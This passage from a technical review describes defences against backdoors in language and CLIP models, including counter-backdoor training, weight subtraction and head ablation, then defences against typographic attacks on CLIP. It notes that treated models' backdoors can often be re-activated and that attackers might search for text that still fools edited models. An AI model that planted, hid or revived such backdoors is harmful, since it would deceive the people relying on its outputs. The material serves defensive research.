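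After this training, the model's final-layer representations of inputs with the attacker's trigger were close to those of inputs with the new triggers, and it gave both the same harmless reply. Lin and colleagues think the strong training signal for the new backdoors overwrites the output of the attacker's backdoor. They then trained the model to answer normally when the new triggers were present, which largely removed the attacker's backdoor too.

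The method reduced the average attack success rate on three language models with seven or eight billion parameters from between 95% and 99% to 4.41%, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed about the same. Ordinary training on clean data left it between 41% and 90%. The method worked less well when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of particular words, and that attack still succeeded 23.07% of the time.

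Lin and colleagues also tested which attention heads the backdoor used. They ablated one head at a time by making it attend equally to all the tokens available to it, instead of zeroing its output. Before the new backdoors were planted, ablation had the largest effect in layer 18, where it lowered the success of the original trigger by an average of 40.19%. Afterwards, the largest effect was in layer 4, where the new backdoors were, and the average reduction was 93.59%.

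They repeated the test on a model that an attacker had poisoned through the human feedback used in its training. For each layer, the table gives the average fall in attack success from ablating a single head. It starts with the layer that mattered most after the backdoor was planted.

| Layer | Before planting | After planting |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 18.9% | 96.0% |
| 4 | 28.4% | 92.8% |
| 6 | 22.3% | 84.7% |
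| 5 | 97.0% | 22.1% |
| 11 | 97.0% | 19.5% |

If an unknown backdoor moves to the same heads as a known one, a defender can use the known trigger to find those heads and ablate them, without needing paired examples for the unknown backdoor. However, a list of components made before further training may be useless afterwards, because the training can move the backdoor.

The evidence for locating the backdoor in a particular layer is stronger than for locating it in a particular head. Before planting, ablating individual heads in the first model's most important layer lowered attack success by 39.8% to 43.2%, so the choice of head made little difference. The figures after planting are hard to interpret because the attacker's trigger by then mostly produces the defender's reply. Lin and colleagues removed the backdoors with training, not ablation, and they haven't tested the method on vision-language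 models.

### Subtracting a backdoor without locating it

Some defences remove a backdoor without identifying any components. Abdelraheem and colleagues first make the backdoor stronger. They train the suspect model a little further on images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label, and record how the weights change. They then move the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\hat{\tau}=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat{\theta}=\theta_b-\alpha\hat{\tau}.$$

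Here $\theta_b$ are the weights of the backdoored model, $\theta_{b+t}$ the weights after the extra training, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move the weights. This works if the backdoor and the model's normal abilities depend on largely separate directions in weight space. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested this by applying the two directions separately and together, and found little interference over a wide range of strengths.

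The method still needs a trigger. In the experiments that withheld the real one, DECREE was used to reconstruct a pattern, and the label the model gave to images with that pattern was taken as the attacker's target label. The table shows the results for two sizes of CLIP, with accuracy measured on ImageNet.

| Model | Trigger | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
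| ViT-B/32 | Patch | 84.48% | 0.33% | 61.69% | 60.29% |
| ViT-B/32 | Noise over the whole image | 99.67% | 0.90% | 61.39% | 55.56% |
| ViT-B/32 | Slight warping | 93.12% | 0.64% | 61.32% | 56.85% |
| ViT-L/14 | Patch | 99.93% | 15.28% | 74.89% | 74.26% |
| ViT-L/14 | Noise over the whole image | 99.94% | 1.20% | 74.76% | 73.68% |
| ViT-L/14 | Slight warping | 99.80% | 0.00% | 74.76% | 74.42% |

BadCLIP has no results with a reconstructed trigger because DECREE doesn't detect it. Subtraction with the real trigger reduced BadCLIP's success rate in the larger model to 0.14%, so the difficulty is recovering the trigger. The patch attack on the larger model is consistent with this, since its success rate after subtraction was 15.28% with the reconstructed trigger and 0.14% with the real one.

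During these tests, the real attack kept weakening after the reconstructed trigger had stopped working altogether. Abdelraheem and colleagues therefore continued for about ten more steps, as long as clean accuracy stayed above a set limit. A defender using COAR-Edit with a reconstructed trigger might likewise need to keep removing components after that trigger stops working.

A direction from one model can also clean another model that has the same trigger. Subtracting a direction found in an ImageNet model reduced attack success to 5.1% or less in models trained on two other datasets, even when the attacker's label was different. This would be useful if the same attack appeared in many public models.

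Unlike ablation, subtraction doesn't require deciding which components to remove, and it can make small changes wherever the extra training changed the weights. This may help with redundant detectors, although the experiments don't test that directly. However, subtraction needs 1,500 to 2,000 triggered images, while the COAR-Edit backdoor test used at most ten pairs. It also doesn't show the defender how the backdoor works.

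### Whether the backdoor is gone

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a defence has removed the backdoor. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that the original backdoors were still present in models treated with existing defences. The usual trigger no longer worked, but a slightly altered version did. An attacker could find such a version even if they could only send the model inputs and see its answers.

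*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reached a similar conclusion and proposed measuring how well a treated model resists attempts to bring the backdoor back. This matters because people often fine-tune models they download.

These findings concern defences in general, and COAR-Edit might do better or worse. Setting a filter's weights to zero removes what that filter computed, but any backup detector elsewhere in the network would remain. Shah and colleagues tested their edited network with the same blue square they had used to choose the filters. A stronger test would also use squares of other colours, sizes and positions, and repeat the measurement after further training.

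### Triggers made from ordinary concepts

Hu and colleagues' attack uses as its trigger something that already appears in photographs, such as an object or a part of one, so nothing in a triggered image looks out of place. The attack still succeeded between 80.6% and 100% of the time after each of the five defences.

The highest of these figures, from CIFAR-10, may be misleading because some of the apparent successes may be airplanes that the model labelled correctly. The results without any defence match those for the concept "airplane", which was also the attacker's label in other tests on that dataset. On the other two datasets, where the trigger was apparently a different concept, between 80.6% and 94.3% remained, still far more than for most of the other attacks.

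Ablating components to remove such a backdoor would probably also damage the model's normal abilities. If the trigger is water, the components that detect it are the ones the model normally uses to recognise water, so removing them would harm that ability. It might be better to target later components that connect water to the attacker's answer, if the model has separate ones. A defender could use COAR-Edit to look for them without exact pairs of images, since its test also works with different photographs, some that contain the concept and some that don't.

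Unlike a planted patch, an ordinary concept used as a trigger also occurs in the defender's clean images. Overall accuracy may barely change, because Hu and colleagues used only the 1% of training images that showed the concept most strongly. But a defender who sorted the model's errors by image content might notice that images containing one concept often get the same wrong label.

If a backdoor is spread over many components, each might contribute too little to stand out in a test that removes one at a time. COAR-Edit's $t$-statistic could still rank these components highly if their effects were consistent, but the defender would have to remove many of them to weaken the attack. The nearest evidence on backdoors spread this way comes from the whole-image triggers that He and colleagues studied.

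## Attention heads that read text in CLIP

Misleading text, unlike an unknown trigger, is easy to reproduce, so Dyslexify can use photographs with added words to find the attention heads that carry written text to CLIP's class token. It then ablates those heads. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues first described the method in August 2025 in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*. They revised the search in February 2026 and published the work at that year's ICLR conference under the title *Dyslexify*.

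Hufe and colleagues looked for text-reading heads in five open CLIP models, from the 12-layer ViT-B to ViT-bigG, which has more than a billion parameters. They removed whole heads, whereas Shah and colleagues had removed 300 separate weight rows.

### When the written word reaches the class token

They first asked at which layer the class token contains the written word. They printed the name of a random class at a random place on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they trained two *linear probes*, classifiers that use only weighted sums of the class token's values. One probe predicted the object and the other predicted the printed word.

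The object probes improved gradually from layer to layer, while the word probes did badly in the early layers and improved abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word probes were more than 99% accurate in all five models, so CLIP's summary of an image almost always contains the word written on it.

Hufe and colleagues also compared probe accuracy before and after each attention block and each MLP. Attention consistently raised it, and MLPs tended to lower it. This is partly expected, since only attention can bring information about the word from the patch tokens to the class token. The probes show at which layers that information arrives, but not where the network recognises the letters, because earlier layers may do that within the patch tokens before any head moves the result to the class token.

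The drop after the MLPs is harder to interpret. Hufe and colleagues suggest that MLPs compress or discard information. To support this, they counted how many independent directions cover 95% of the variation in the class token across images. In ViT-B this number rose after attention and fell after MLPs, most clearly in layers 3 to 7, but the pattern didn't hold throughout the model. But a linear probe would also get worse if an MLP kept the information in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

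### Scoring heads by their attention to text

To find the heads that bring in the word, Hufe and colleagues added text to 10,000 photographs, always at the bottom centre. They then measured how much of each head's attention fell on that region. Let $A_{i,\ell}(x)_t$ be the weight that the class token gives to patch $t$ of image $x$ in head $i$ of layer $\ell$, and let $M$ be the set of patches in the text region. The *typographic attention score* is

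$$T_{i,\ell}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t\in M}A_{i,\ell}(x)_t}{\sum_{t}A_{i,\ell}(x)_t},$$

where $D$ is the set of photographs and the lower sum runs over all the patches. The weight that the class token gives to itself doesn't count.

In ViT-B the average score was 26.9%, close to the 21.4% that a head would get by spreading its attention evenly over the image. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored roughly 80%. The word probes began to improve sharply only after the layers with these heads. The same was true of the larger models.

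The score can mislead in two ways. First, it leaves out the weight that the class token gives itself. If the class token in one head gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.6 to the text and 0.2 to the rest of the picture, the score is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 75%. A head with weights of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 also scores 75%, although it takes almost nothing from the text. Second, the text is always in the same place, so a head that attends to the bottom of every picture would score high even if it did not respond to text. Subtracting the head's score on the same photographs without text would correct for this second problem.

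### Searching for the heads to remove

The score only determines the order in which Dyslexify tries the heads. Starting with the highest-scoring head, the search ablates each candidate together with the heads already selected, and measures accuracy on clean images and on images with added text. If ablating the candidate doesn't improve accuracy on the images with added text, the search restores that head and tries the next one. It stops when clean accuracy falls 1 percentage point below the original model's, or after restoring ten heads in a row.

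Each step requires only running the model, without computing gradients. With the full ImageNet-100 training set, the search took about an hour for ViT-B and six and a half hours for ViT-L on one data-centre GPU. Hufe and colleagues report that the search finds nearly the same heads with a much smaller random sample.

The 2025 version of the search checked only clean accuracy and removed every head in order until it reached the limit. This raised the number of heads removed from 13 to 29 in ViT-L and lowered it from 59 to 26 in ViT-bigG, so the selection depends on the search rule as well as on the model. On ImageNet-100 images with added text, ViT-bigG gained 16.7 points with 26 heads removed, compared with 15.5 points with 59 removed, which suggests that many of the original 59 had little to do with the attack.

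The newer search can also miss redundant heads because it checks attacked accuracy. If either of two heads can carry the word alone, removing just one doesn't help, so the search restores each in turn. The earlier version would have removed both if clean accuracy allowed it. If each head carries only part of the word, removing either should help a little, and the newer search can remove both.

Dyslexify zeroes only a head's output to the class token, so information about the text remains in the patch tokens. A later head that the search didn't select could still carry it to the class token. Systems that use the patch tokens directly, such as LLaVA, would also receive it, and Hufe and colleagues name this as a limitation.

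### Results on printed and handwritten words

The table shows how many heads the revised search removed, and accuracy on ImageNet-100 before and after.

| Model | Heads removed | Attacked accuracy before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
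| ViT-g | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

The head totals come from Hufe and colleagues and are based on 12 heads per layer in every model. ViT-B does have 12, but the standard designs of the four larger models have 16. ViT-L would then have 384 heads, and the 29 removed would be 7.6% of them instead of the 10.1% in the paper. The error is probably only in the count, but if the search also covered only 12 heads per layer, it left a quarter of the heads in the larger models untested.

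The ablation raised accuracy on attacked images by 16.7 to 22.1 points. In ViT-B, the printed words lowered accuracy by 27 points relative to clean images before the ablation and by 8 points after it. ViT-g has the largest remaining gap, at 14 points, though some of that is presumably because the words cover part of the picture.

No model lost more than 0.7 points on clean ImageNet-100 images, and ViT-B improved slightly. But the 1-point limit applies only to the kind of images used in the search, and ViT-L lost 1.2 points on photographs of food and 1.7 on aircraft.

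The search used words in three ordinary computer fonts, so handwriting is a more demanding test. Hufe and colleagues tested the ablation on photographs with misleading words handwritten on sticky notes, taken from RTA-100 (1,000 images), Materzyńska and colleagues' set (180) and PAINT (110). The table gives accuracy after the ablation, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

| Model | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT |
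|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 68.3% (+12.0) | 85.0% (+31.1) | 72.7% (+14.6) |
| ViT-L | 71.0% (+16.6) | 60.6% (+10.0) | 76.4% (+14.6) |
| ViT-H | 68.3% (+15.2) | 72.2% (+26.7) | 70.9% (+21.8) |
| ViT-g | 62.0% (+12.0) | 67.2% (+9.4) | 71.8% (+16.4) |
| ViT-bigG | 72.9% (+11.9) | 68.3% (+20.0) | 69.1% (+21.8) |

Every model improved on every collection, which is good evidence that the heads respond to writing in general and not only to printed fonts. But the gains vary a lot and don't grow with model size. The small size of the collections explains only part of this variation. With 180 photographs, an accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points, but ViT-B gained 21 points more than ViT-L on the same photographs.

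Removing more heads didn't always improve accuracy on handwritten attacks either. In ViT-L, removing 29 heads instead of 13 raised accuracy on RTA-100 from 61.6% to 71.0%, but lowered it from 65.0% to 60.6% on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues. That drop amounts to eight photographs, so it could be due to chance.

Another group, Liu, Ye and colleagues, has since rerun Dyslexify in two 2026 papers. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, they gave it only 0.1% of the ImageNet training set, about 1,300 images. The gain averaged 14.5 points over the five models and the three handwritten collections, compared with 17 in the original results. The second rerun, in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, gave a gain of 15 points.

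The average gain therefore changes little with less data, but the results for individual models can change a lot. On the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, ViT-H fell from 72.2% in the original to 53.9% in the rerun with less data, while ViT-g rose from 67.2% to 75.6%. Hufe and colleagues may be right that a smaller sample yields nearly the same heads, but about 1,300 images seems too few for some models. A defender would need to test the model they plan to use, preferably on real notes.

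### A model for skin lesions

Hufe and colleagues also applied Dyslexify to WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L that classifies images of skin lesions. A successful attack on this model could make it label a malignant lesion as benign. The researchers printed misleading labels on images from four datasets. They ran the search on one of these, ISIC2019, where the model classifies lesions as benign or malignant, and tested the edited model on all four.

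| Image set | Clean accuracy before | After | Attacked accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | 77.8% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 70.9% |
| Melanoma | 84.1% | 84.4% | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| BCN20k | 32.0% | 32.5% | 19.7% | 26.5% |
| HAM10k | 35.7% | 40.2% | 19.5% | 24.4% |

The best result is on the melanoma set, where accuracy on attacked images rose by 19.3 points to 81.4%. The added text lowered accuracy by 22 points before the ablation and by only 3 after it.

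On HAM10k, which has seven diagnostic categories, removing the heads raised accuracy by 4.9 points on attacked images and 4.5 points on clean ones. The text lowered accuracy by 16.2 points before the ablation and 15.8 after it, so the ablation slightly improved the model on this set in general but gave almost no protection against the attack. On BCN20k, which has eight categories, the drop caused by the text shrank by about half, from 12.3 points to 6.0. The search used ISIC2019, which includes images from HAM10k and BCN20k, so these two sets are not fully independent of it.

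How much a medical model relies on writing may depend on its training images. Hufe and colleagues found that word probes did better in WhyXrayCLIP, a similar model for X-rays, than in the lesion model. They suggest this is because X-rays often carry printed markers, such as an "R" for the right side. A model that uses such markers might lose useful information if its text-reading heads were removed.

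### Moving a head's attention away from the text

Hufe and colleagues also ran a test that avoids zeroing, which can itself disturb the later layers. The selected heads stay on and only their attention changes. They set the weight that the class token gives to itself to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescale the weights on the patches so that everything still adds up to 1:

$$A^{\alpha}=\Big[\alpha,\;(1-\alpha)\frac{A^{*}}{\sum_t A^{*}_t}\Big].$$

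Here $A^{*}$ is the list of the head's original weights on the patches. For the head with weights of 0.2 on the class token, 0.6 on the text and 0.2 on the rest of the picture, setting $\alpha=0.9$ reduces the weight on the text to 0.075 and the weight on the rest to 0.025. The text still gets three times as much weight as the rest, but much less of either reaches the class token.

Hufe and colleagues tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 on ImageNet-100 images with added text, and recorded the probabilities that CLIP gave to the object and to the written word. As $\alpha$ rose, the word became less likely and the object more likely. This is better causal evidence than ablation alone, because general damage to the network could hardly explain why turning the heads up strengthens the attack and turning them down weakens it.

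According to both the formula and the main text, attention to the class token weakens the attack. The caption of the figure with these results defines $\alpha$ the other way round, as the share of attention on the patches, so a reader who combines it with the formula would conclude the opposite. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu and colleagues also found that attention to the class token weakens the attack when they varied $\alpha$ in heads chosen by a different method. Accuracy on attacked images rose steadily up to $\alpha=1$, while clean accuracy barely changed.

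A high $\alpha$ also resembles how these heads behave when an image contains no text. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, even when there is no text to attend to. Hufe and colleagues observed that the selected heads then put much of this weight on the class token, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 therefore gives the later layers roughly what they receive from an image without text, so it disrupts them less than zeroing the heads does.

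Hufe and colleagues warn that attackers could use knowledge of how these heads work to design images that draw more of the heads' attention to the patches. They did not test Dyslexify against attacks designed to get around it, arguing that an attacker can't use gradients to optimise written text. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions without gradients and keep any that still fool the edited model.

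The attention score is also weak evidence of what a head passes on. A head could attend strongly to a printed sign and pass on its colour or shape instead of its words. Liu and colleagues raise this objection to Dyslexify, arguing that its ranking may reflect correlation rather than causation. The search partly guards against this because it keeps only heads whose removal improves attacked accuracy. But it tries heads in order of their scores and stops after ten failures in a row, so it could stop before reaching a head that passes on the words if enough heads ranked above it attend to text without doing so.

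## Finding text-reading heads from what they encode

Dyslexify ranks heads by their attention to text, which doesn't show what they pass on. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu and colleagues examined each head's output to find this out. They broke the output into simpler parts, called *features*, and used two scores to find the heads whose features mostly concern text.

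### Sparse dictionaries

The output of one attention head in ViT-B is a vector of 64 numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. A *sparse dictionary* describes this vector with a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a photograph of a duck beside a sign, one active feature might represent ducks and another printed letters.

Researchers usually learn such a dictionary by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that takes the finished model's internal vectors as input. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into a list of activations, one per feature, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

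$$x \approx b+\sum_j f_j(x)\,n_j .$$

Here $f_j(x)$ is the activation of feature $j$, $n_j$ is the feature's direction, and $b$ is a constant. Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping nearly all the activations at zero. Because training uses no labels, researchers interpret a feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

Earlier work applied this to whole layers of CLIP. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, compared each feature's average activation on ordinary images and on copies with added words. They zeroed the features more active on the copies, along with features pointing in similar directions. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, zeroing 495 of 49,152 features raised accuracy from 66% to 72% on RTA-100 and from 54% to 79% on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues. ImageNet accuracy fell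 by 0.7 points.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) estimated each feature's contribution to CLIP's predictions by multiplying its activation by its gradient, then looked for images on which a feature contributed far more than usual. They found over 220 failure cases, with writing in the image as one of four recurring causes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) took another approach, steering the pathways that carry text, and lowered the success rate of attacks using large text from 39.1% to 2.8%.

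A feature of a whole layer doesn't show which head supplied the text. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a separate encoder for every head. Each ViT-B head gets 1,024 features, 16 for each of its 64 numbers. A shared decoder combines the features of all the heads in a layer to predict what the attention block adds to the token vectors:

$$z=\sigma\big([W_1x_1,\dots,W_hx_h]+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{o}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z+b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

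Here $x_i$ is the output of head $i$, $W_i$ is its encoder, and $\sigma$ keeps the 128 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{o}$ and the attention block's real output. This design is a *transcoder* because it predicts a later value instead of rebuilding its input. Liu and colleagues trained it on unlabelled ImageNet photographs for the last fifth of each model's layers.

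Another dictionary of the same size, with one encoder for all the heads, had features spread so widely that the most important head for a feature supplied only 10% to 14% of its signal, compared with 6% to 8% by chance. Such features can't be meaningfully assigned to a single head. Separate encoders solve this problem but describe the output less accurately. In ViT-B, they left 8.8% to 12.0% of the variation unexplained, compared with 6.8% to 9.4% for the single encoder.

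### The Clarity Score

A feature that stands for ducks is active on images that resemble one another. A feature that stands for printed letters is active on product labels, watermarks and book covers, which may have nothing else in common. The *Clarity Score* measures this difference. If $e_1,\dots,e_N$ are CLIP's vectors for the $N$ images that activate feature $c$ most, the score is their average cosine similarity over all pairs:

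$$\mathrm{CS}(c)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{e_i\cdot e_j}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_j\|} .$$

Suppose the three images that most activate a feature have pairwise similarities of 0.72, 0.68 and 0.76. The feature's Clarity Score is the average, 0.72. Three unrelated images that all contain writing might have similarities of 0.25, 0.31 and 0.19, for a score of 0.25. These numbers are invented, but real scores are close to them. Liu and colleagues illustrate two text features from ViT-B that score 0.23 and 0.27, and two object features that score 0.70 and 0.72.

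A head's score is the average over its features, and a head with a low score is likely to be a text-reading head. Computing the score requires no labels or added text. Liu and colleagues used the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, but rankings from different 1,000-image samples still had correlations of at least 0.90.

A low score can also mean that a feature has no clear meaning. Researchers first used the Clarity Score to judge how interpretable a feature is, and Dreyer and colleagues found that most features of ViT-L's final class token had unexpectedly low clarity. Weakly active features scored especially low. A head with many vague features could therefore look like a text-reading head. The score also uses CLIP to measure similarity, and CLIP may rate unrelated pictures as similar because they contain the same word.

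### The Text Attribution Score

The second score uses images with text in a known place. Liu and colleagues shrank each photograph and printed a word in the free strip along a randomly chosen side. The word doesn't cover the object and, unlike in Dyslexify's search images, its position varies, so always attending to the same place does little to raise a head's score.

For every feature, the score measures how much its activation depends on attention to the text. Let $a_t$ be the weight that the class token gives to token $t$, and let $g_t$ be the strength of the feature in what the head would pass on from that token. The head's total contribution to the feature is $b_c=\sum_t a_t g_t$. If $s_t$ is the raw attention score from which the head computes $a_t$, then

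$$\frac{\partial b_c}{\partial s_t}=a_t\,(g_t-b_c).$$

This gradient is positive when token $t$ carries the feature more strongly than the head's weighted average, so that more attention to it would raise the activation. Liu and colleagues set negative values to zero and average the rest over the text patches, which gives $\mathrm{TAS}_{\text{text}}$, and over all other patches, which gives $\mathrm{TAS}_{\text{other}}$. The *normalised Text Attribution Score* (nTAS) is

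$$\mathrm{nTAS}=\frac{\mathrm{TAS}_{\text{text}}}{\mathrm{TAS}_{\text{text}}+\mathrm{TAS}_{\text{other}}} .$$

The table applies this to one feature from each of two invented heads. The two heads have the same attention weights on a text patch and two other patches.

| Token | Attention, both heads | Feature strength, head 1 | Gradient, head 1 | Feature strength, head 2 | Gradient, head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
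| Class token | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.26 | 0.0 | −0.16 |
| Text patch | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.35 | 0.2 | −0.30 |
| Patch A | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.04 | 3.0 | 0.44 |
| Patch B | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.13 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

For head 1, the text patch has a positive gradient of 0.35, and the other two patches average 0.02. The nTAS is 0.35 divided by 0.37, or 0.95. For head 2, the text patch has a negative gradient, so the nTAS is 0. Dyslexify's attention score is 62.5% for both heads because it doesn't account for what the heads pass on.

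The nTAS is a ratio, so a head can score high while passing on little text. If all the gradients for head 1 were a hundred times smaller, it would still score 0.95. The gradient only estimates how a small change in attention would affect a feature, although Liu and colleagues describe the score as causal. Finding out whether a head matters for the prediction requires suppressing it and measuring accuracy.

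The two scores largely agree, which is encouraging because they start from different measurements. In all 29 layers that make up the last fifth of the five models, heads with low Clarity Scores tended to have high nTAS. Liu and colleagues found no consistent relation in the earliest layers they tested.

### From scores to a list of heads

Liu and colleagues average nTAS over a head's features, as they do with the Clarity Score, and select the heads that stand out from the rest of their layer. The threshold is

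$$\tau=\mathrm{mean}(H)+\beta\cdot\mathrm{std}(H),$$

where $H$ is the set of head scores in the layer. For the Clarity Score, $\beta$ is −1 and heads below the threshold count as text-reading heads. If the heads in a layer have a mean score of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.08, the rule selects those below 0.42. For nTAS, $\beta$ is positive and the rule selects heads above the threshold. Liu and colleagues chose its value with a small set of synthetic attacks.

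The threshold is relative, so the rule will select heads in most layers whether or not any of them reads text. In a normal distribution, about 16% of values are more than one standard deviation below the mean, or about two of the twelve heads in a ViT-B layer.

To test the rankings, Liu and colleagues suppressed each late head on its own and measured how much accuracy on attacked images rose. The table gives the rank correlation between these gains and each score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score ranks the heads in the same order as the gains.

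| Score | ViT-B | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score, separate encoders | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Clarity Score, single encoder | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| nTAS, separate encoders | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| nTAS, single encoder | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ratio without a dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Separate encoders clearly improve the Clarity Score but make almost no difference to nTAS. A similar gradient ratio computed without a dictionary ranked the heads better than nTAS. A defender who can add text to images therefore doesn't seem to need a dictionary to rank heads. The dictionary is more useful to a defender who wants to avoid synthetic text or see what a head's features represent. The test suppresses one head at a time, so it underestimates the importance of heads that can compensate for each other.

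### Accuracy with the selected heads suppressed

Liu and colleagues suppressed the selected heads by making the class token attend only to itself, the strongest setting in Dyslexify's reweighting test. They used the same five sizes of CLIP as Hufe and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy over the five models.

| Images | No heads suppressed | Heads chosen by Clarity Score | Heads chosen by nTAS |
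|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 55.1% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 45.6% | 82.4% | 75.8% |
| PAINT | 55.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Synthetic scenes | 57.7% | 75.3% | 76.7% |
| Clean ImageNet-100 | 81.5% | 80.5% | 81.1% |

The synthetic scenes are 5,000 ImageNet-100 photographs to which an image-editing model added a misleading word in one of seven forms, such as a neon sign, a billboard or an engraved metal plate. They add variety to the handwritten collections, which consist mostly of household objects with sticky notes. The editing model sometimes misspelled or garbled the words, which may weaken some of these attacks.

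Accuracy rose for every model on every attacked set. The largest gain was 46.9 points, for ViT-H on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, using heads chosen by the Clarity Score. The smallest gains were for ViT-L on PAINT, at 6.4 points with the Clarity Score and 4.5 with nTAS. PAINT is small, and the 95% confidence intervals for both gains include zero.

The Clarity Score's lead on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues comes largely from ViT-bigG, where it raised accuracy from 42.5% to 83.1%, while nTAS reached 66.9%. In the other four models, the accuracies from the two methods were within 7 points of each other. But the Clarity Score also lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points in ViT-bigG, compared with at most 0.8 points in any other model, so the heads it selected there probably included some that help to recognise objects.

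### Suppressing a head only when its output is large

A text-reading head should contribute little when there is no text, so the size of its output may show whether it is carrying a word. Liu and colleagues use this to decide separately for each image whether to suppress a selected head. They measure the length of the vector that head $i$ adds to the class token:

$$\varphi_i(x)=\Big\|\Big(\sum_t a_t v_t\Big)^{\!\top} W^O_{(i)}\Big\| .$$

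Here $v_t$ is what the head takes from token $t$, and $W^O_{(i)}$ is the matrix that maps the head's output into the class token. On a set of unlabelled clean images, they record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of this length. They then suppress the head only when

$$\frac{\varphi_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}>\theta .$$

If a head's output has a mean length of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on clean images, a threshold of $\theta=1$ means suppressing the head when the length exceeds 2.4 and leaving it unchanged otherwise. The check adds very little computation because the model computes the output anyway.

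With heads chosen by the Clarity Score, this gated version reduced the average clean loss from 1.0 point to 0.2. It also protected less well, with accuracy falling from 69.9% to 67.7% on RTA-100 and from 82.4% to 76.8% on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues. With heads chosen by nTAS, the clean loss shrank only from 0.4 points to 0.3, while accuracy on the same two sets fell to 69.4% and 73.0%.

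Gating made the most difference in ViT-bigG. The table shows the results with heads chosen by the Clarity Score.

| Images | No heads suppressed | Always suppressed | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet-100 | 85.4% | 82.1% | 84.9% |
| RTA-100 | 60.9% | 74.7% | 70.6% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 42.5% | 83.1% | 74.4% |
| PAINT | 50.0% | 70.9% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic scenes | 62.4% | 75.2% | 76.9% |

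Before rounding, the loss on clean images fell from 3.3 points to 0.4. Liu and colleagues also give a starting loss of 2.9 points, measured on half of the clean images. Gating improved accuracy on the synthetic scenes even under attack, including on the half they hadn't used to choose $\theta$. This supports the view that some of the selected heads in ViT-bigG normally help recognise objects.

The choice of $\theta$ explains why gating sometimes changes little. Liu and colleagues tried seven values and kept the one with the highest accuracy on attacked images, without considering clean accuracy. For nTAS, this was the lowest value, 0.25, in three of the five models. If a head's output length is normally distributed across clean images, it exceeds this threshold on about 40% of them, and the gate suppresses the head each time. At a threshold of 1.5, the value chosen for the Clarity Score in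 ViT-bigG, this would happen on about 7% of clean images.

Choosing $\theta$ this way also requires attacked images with known labels, so the gated defence as tested needs labels even though the Clarity Score can select heads without them. The gate can't distinguish an attack from useful writing. A large output shows at most that a head has detected text, so the gate would suppress the head even when the owner wants the model to read that text.

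### Random directions instead of a dictionary

In July 2026, Liu and colleagues published *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, which uses nTAS without training a dictionary. The same six researchers wrote both papers, though neither paper cites the other. Both use the same gradient formula, the same five CLIP models and the same way of suppressing heads. The dictionaries, the Clarity Score and gating appear only in the other paper.

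The July method replaces the learned features with random directions in each head's output, again using 16 per output dimension. It computes nTAS for every direction and averages the results. Scoring one model's heads with 1,280 images took between 7.5 and 45.7 seconds on a data-centre GPU.

The results were about as good as those with the dictionary. Average accuracy on RTA-100 rose by 16.5 points, compared with 15.7 for the dictionary version of nTAS. On the synthetic scenes, it rose by about 19 points with both methods. Clean accuracy fell by 0.5 points. The July paper also measured how often the models chose the written word, which fell from 38.0% to 17.4% on RTA-100, averaged over the five models.

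Results on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues are harder to compare. The undefended models average 51.3% in the July paper and 45.6% in the other. Both papers describe a set of 171 images, but their percentages correspond to 180 photographs in the July paper and 160 in the other.

The July paper explains the use of random directions as a lottery, in which at least one of many tickets should win. If a random direction has probability $p$ of matching the text feature well, the number of directions needed for a success probability $P$ is

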